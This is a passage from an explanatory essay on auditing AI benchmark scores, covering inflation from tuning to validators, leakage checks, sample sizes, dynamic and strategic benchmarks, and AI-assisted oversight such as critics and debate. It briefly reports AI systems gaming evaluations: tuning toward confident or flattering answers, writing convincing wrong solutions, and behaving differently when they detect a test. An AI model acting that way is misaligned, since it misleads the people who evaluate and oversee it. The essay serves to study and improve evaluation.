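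The audit can also mislead, because the two tests may cover different material and different pupils may take them. When Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose in 1998, a researcher had to check whether the rise came from leaving out pupils with disabilities, and found that it did not (Hoff, 1999, *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*).

A bigger problem is that chance can distort the results from a small set of fresh verdicts, as it does with NAEP. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared 750 two-year trends in state tests with NAEP from 2009 to 2024 and found that state tests overstated progress by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. After correction for noise, the two kinds of trend correlated at between 0.74 and 0.83, so the state tests were inflated but still informative. More than half of the variation in NAEP's own two-year changes was noise,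 and state results corrected for their average bias and for noise were sometimes a better guide to the true NAEP trend than the measured NAEP trend was. Researchers may likewise get a better estimate by combining a small set of fresh verdicts with the larger, biased benchmark than by relying on either alone.

### Re-judging an AI system

To audit an AI system in this way, researchers would give the same new prompts to versions from before and after tuning, then have the answers judged several times, under better and better conditions. The figures below are made up.

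| Source of the score | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored benchmark | 62 | 74 | 12 |
| New people, original procedure | 60 | 69 | 9 |
| New people with more time and evidence | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| Results when people used the answers | 50 | 54 | 4 |

In this example, 3 of the 12 points disappear when new people judge new answers, so they probably came from chance errors or from adaptation to the old items. Another 4 disappear when validators can check more carefully, so they came from a bias that the original validators and their replacements shared. The last point comes from something that even careful validators missed. METR's review by project maintainers compared two of these rows, but without a matched pair of systems.

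Stricter judging lowers the scores of untuned systems too, so the falling scores in each column aren't evidence for or against tuning. Stricter judging can also widen or narrow the gaps between scores, as the new CIFAR-10 test did. Including several systems that nobody tuned for the benchmark helps because their scores show how large a gain on the new measure usually goes with a 12-point gain on the old one.

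A separate audit is expensive, and it often arrives late. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, propose putting audit questions inside the main test. They treat a test score as depending on many elements of performance. An element's test weight is the amount by which the score rises when performance on that element improves,

λᵢ = ∂(score) / ∂πᵢ

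where πᵢ is performance on element i. Its inference weight is how much the element matters to the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Preparation inflates scores most when it concentrates on elements with a high test weight and a low inference weight. For example, a guide to Massachusetts's school exam told pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions about right-angled triangles usually had whole-number answers. An audit question would use a triangle whose sides are not whole numbers.

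In a chatbot benchmark meant to measure correctness, a confident tone strongly raises a reply's score but is no evidence that the reply is correct. Audit items could include questions that call for a hesitant answer, or conversations in which the user is wrong. If a new version gains 10 points on ordinary items and nothing on the audit items, its developers have probably tuned it to the validators' preferences.

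### How many verdicts an audit needs

Suppose a system scores about 70% on a benchmark, and researchers want to know whether its score on a new set of items is 3 points lower. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of items they need in each set is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the score and d is the gap. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.03, n is 7.84 × 0.42 / 0.0009, or about 3,700.

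Detecting a 1-point gap requires nine times as many items as detecting a 3-point gap. With 500 items in each set, the size of SWE-bench Verified, researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more. Comparing two gains takes more items, because all four scores contain chance error. Detecting a 3-point difference between the gain on old items and the gain on new ones requires about 7,300 items in each of the four sets.

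Researchers need far fewer answers if new people judge the same ones as the old panel, because easy and hard items affect both scores equally. If the old and new verdicts differ on 15% of answers, about 1,300 answers are enough to detect a 3-point gap. But this method checks only the verdicts, so a system that has memorised the items keeps its advantage with both panels.

Few benchmark builders do this kind of arithmetic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that only 16% of the 445 papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning the top systems' scores were too close to distinguish the systems well. On such a benchmark, a 3-point inflation could be larger than the leader's advantage.

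Checks for leakage take less work. Researchers can reword the questions and see whether the score falls, or plant markers in a benchmark before releasing it and later look for them in a model's answers. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) audited several models for contamination and found suspicious gains in many of them, but to different degrees, so two models with similar scores may not deserve equal trust. However, a model that has learned the substance of a leaked answer can also answer a reworded question. *CleanScore* (2026) therefore warns that an unchanged score after rewording is much stronger evidence against memorised wording than against contamination in general.

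### What each safeguard removes, and its price

Evaluators can keep test items private and limit how often developers may submit systems. This slows both leakage and adaptation to errors in the stored verdicts. Methods such as the reusable holdout and the Ladder slow adaptation further by revealing less with each score. But outsiders can't inspect a private test, and researchers found many of the wrong answer keys and unfair coding tasks described earlier only because they could read the items. The items also aren't fully private when a company runs its own model, because the company receives every question an evaluator sends.

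New items and new validators remove the advantage that a system gained from the old ones. But items that look new can still be predictable. Texas wrote a new state test every year and published the old one, yet scores on the state test rose faster than the state's NAEP scores. Klein and colleagues note that the test's format and content changed very little. Koretz and Béguin found similar repetition in other school tests, where some questions were almost copies of earlier ones. Test designers sometimes write similar questions deliberately, to keep scores comparable over time. Benchmark builders who want comparable scores face the same conflict, because similar items are easier to predict.

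Giving validators more time and better evidence reduces the errors they make from rushing, but 3,700 verdicts take 185 hours at 3 minutes each and 1,850 hours at 30 minutes each. Extra time also doesn't correct preferences that people would keep after reflection, or mistakes about facts they have no means of checking. Statistical corrections such as Arena's style control take far less work, but they work only for biases that someone has thought to measure.

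Developers can have one group of people train a system and another score it, as OpenAI did with a second group of labellers for InstructGPT. The system then gets no credit for learning the habits of particular people. But the developer has to recruit and instruct both groups, and two groups from the same source will probably share many biases. Consumer products often lack this separation. OpenAI, for example, relied on users' approval both to train and to select its flattering GPT-4o update.

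Scoring by outcomes avoids opinion altogether. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluators should measure how a system changes what people can do:

U = C_after − C_before

Here C is a list of measured abilities, such as how well a programmer writes secure code or how much a student remembers a month later. Evaluators can compare people's performance with and without the system to see whether it helps them at the time. They have to test people without the system, before and after a period of use, to see whether it leaves them more capable. The paper keeps results for different groups separate, because a tool that helps experts and harms beginners can look good on average.

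A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests. In hospital use, it missed 67% of cases and raised alarms for 18% of patients, according to a 2021 study that Mondal and Bhardwaj cite. Checking outcomes can reveal such failures, but outcomes take time to appear and depend on many things besides the system. Some are also poor measures of what matters. Mondal and Bhardwaj mention a health program that used patients' costs to measure their medical needs, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients.

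### Why refreshed benchmarks can stall

Some benchmark builders add items that the current best model gets wrong. People write or select these items, developers train a new model on them, and people then look for items that the new model gets wrong. The builders hope that such a dynamic benchmark will keep driving progress. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2023) studied how far this process can go in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*.

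The researchers assume that a perfect model exists and that developers can always train a model with an error rate of at most ε on the data they receive. Three rounds are then enough to reach an error rate of the order of ε². If ε is 10%, that is 1% times some constant. They prove that further rounds may not bring any improvement. The new data concentrates on the latest model's mistakes, so a model trained on it may get cases wrong that earlier models got right, and nothing in the benchmark is guaranteed to prevent this. Progress also stalled in simulations on two popular datasets.

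Wrong verdicts make the result worse. One likely reason is that they account for a larger share of a model's apparent failures as the model improves. Suppose every question has two possible answers, validators choose the wrong one for 2% of questions, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, about 16% of its apparent failures are really the validators' mistakes. If the model improves until it is wrong 1% of the time, the share rises to 67%. When people collect those failures to train the next model, it learns mostly from wrong labels.

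Shirali and colleagues also analysed a design that nests some rounds of collection and training inside others. It guarantees more progress but is much more complicated to run. Their theorem does not apply to benchmarks that only replace old questions with new ones from the same kind of source, because those don't select for the current model's mistakes.

### Making real improvement the best strategy

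Developers can prepare for a benchmark without seeing its questions. If they know it covers only mathematics and law, they have a reason to neglect medicine. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Strategic Evaluation* how an evaluator could make broad improvement the developer's most profitable choice.

The researchers describe a game in which the evaluator announces how it will choose tasks, the developer builds a system, and the evaluator then publishes the score. A task here means a whole kind of test, such as medical questions. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer optimises for those and can ignore everything else. They prove that no fixed set that leaves out relevant tasks can guarantee the best result for society.

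Their alternative is for the evaluator to choose one task at random from a private collection. Suppose mathematics, law, medicine and translation matter equally to society, and the developer thinks each has a 25% chance of being tested. The developer's expected score is then the average across all four, so the system that maximises it is also the best for society. This works even if the evaluator has no medical test, provided the developer believes the evaluator might have one.

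If the developer's beliefs are wrong, society's loss is at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

where μ is the true importance of each task, π is the developer's belief about how likely each one is to appear, and B is the largest possible difference between two systems' scores on any task. TV is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the differences between μ and π. If the developer believed that the probabilities were 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, TV would be 0.1 and the loss at most 0.4B. That is a loose limit, but it falls to zero when the beliefs are correct.

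A score from a single task is very noisy, and testing more tasks in each round tells the developer more about the private collection. With k tasks in each round, the limit on society's loss after t rounds is proportional to

kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and 4 tested each time, this fraction reaches 0.2 after 25 rounds. With 32 tested each time it reaches 0.67, although the noise in each score is only about a third as large.

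The evaluator can recover by finding and filling gaps in its collection of tests, for example after users report failures that no test predicted. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, sorted by eight underlying skills. The evaluator started with tests for only four of the skills. The loss kept growing unless the evaluator filled the gaps, in which case it rose at first and then fell. Faster correction allowed the evaluator to reveal more tasks safely. The loss was worst when the evaluator published many tasks and rarely updated them, which the researchers say is how many benchmarks operate.

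The design depends on beliefs that are hard to measure, and on evaluators adding tests faster than they usually do. HELM, a collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. The theory also assumes that each task measures real performance. If the people who score the tasks all favor confident answers, the developer's best strategy is to make its system sound confident on every task. Random selection then broadens what developers work on without making the verdicts more accurate.

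### AI help for validators

Validators could check more in the same time if another model pointed out likely mistakes. OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), where a model called CriticGPT wrote critiques of code. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported nonexistent bugs. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

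Another approach is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), people chose between answers to questions from QuALITY without access to the passages. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. The debaters could quote from the passage, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so they could reliably check at least some claims.

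Developers can also train a system to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024), a model learned to write mathematical solutions that a smaller model could verify. People with little time became better at judging its honest solutions. The researchers also trained the model to write convincing wrong solutions, and people became worse at spotting those. So this training helps validators only if the system is also trained to be correct.

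Later work is closer to ordinary validation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested people who already had views about COVID-19, and found that they judged claims more accurately after a debate between two models than after advice from one. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a way to check the benchmarks themselves, in which a statistical test finds questions that unusually many models get wrong and a language model helps decide which ones people should review. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had flaws. In one case, the scoring program had rejected "$5.00" because the answer key said "$5". After one benchmark was corrected, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

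The method saves reviewers' time, but because it looks for questions that models fail, it is likely to miss a wrong answer key that matches most models' answers. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents reported fewer broken tasks than engineers did. Models' suggestions can also influence the people who see them, as may have happened when annotators relabelled ImageNet with such suggestions in view.

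The main danger is that the helper makes the same mistakes as the system under test. Suppose a system gives 10 wrong answers and a validator catches 6 of them. A helper that independently catches 70% of errors would leave about one of the remaining 4 undetected. A helper that misses the same errors as the validator would leave all 4, and one that shares the system's errors might also lead the validator to accept some of the 6 it would have caught alone. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges give higher scores to systems similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Choosing a helper from a different company may therefore protect less than it seems to. A better check is to plant known errors of the kind that tuned systems make and count how many the validator catches with and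 without help.

Newer models also detect more often that they are being tested. This limits every safeguard, because a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. The table compares how the main safeguards affect each source of error.

| Safeguard | Chance error | Habits of particular validators | Shared bias | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private items, limited submissions | Slows adaptation to it | Slows adaptation to them | No effect | Slows it |
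| New items judged by new people | Replaces old errors with unrelated ones | Removes the system's advantage | Little effect | Removes it until the new items spread |
| More time and evidence | Reduces it | Reduces some | Reduces errors made in haste | No effect |
| Separate people for training and scoring | Stops errors in training verdicts from recurring in the score | Removes the system's advantage | No effect | No effect |
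| Real outcomes | Often adds noise | Removes them | Removes most of it if the outcome is well chosen | Removes it if the tasks are new |
| Random choice of private tasks | Adds noise | No effect | No effect | Slows it |
| AI critiques and debate | Reduces it | May reduce them | Reduces it only where the helper does not share it | No effect |
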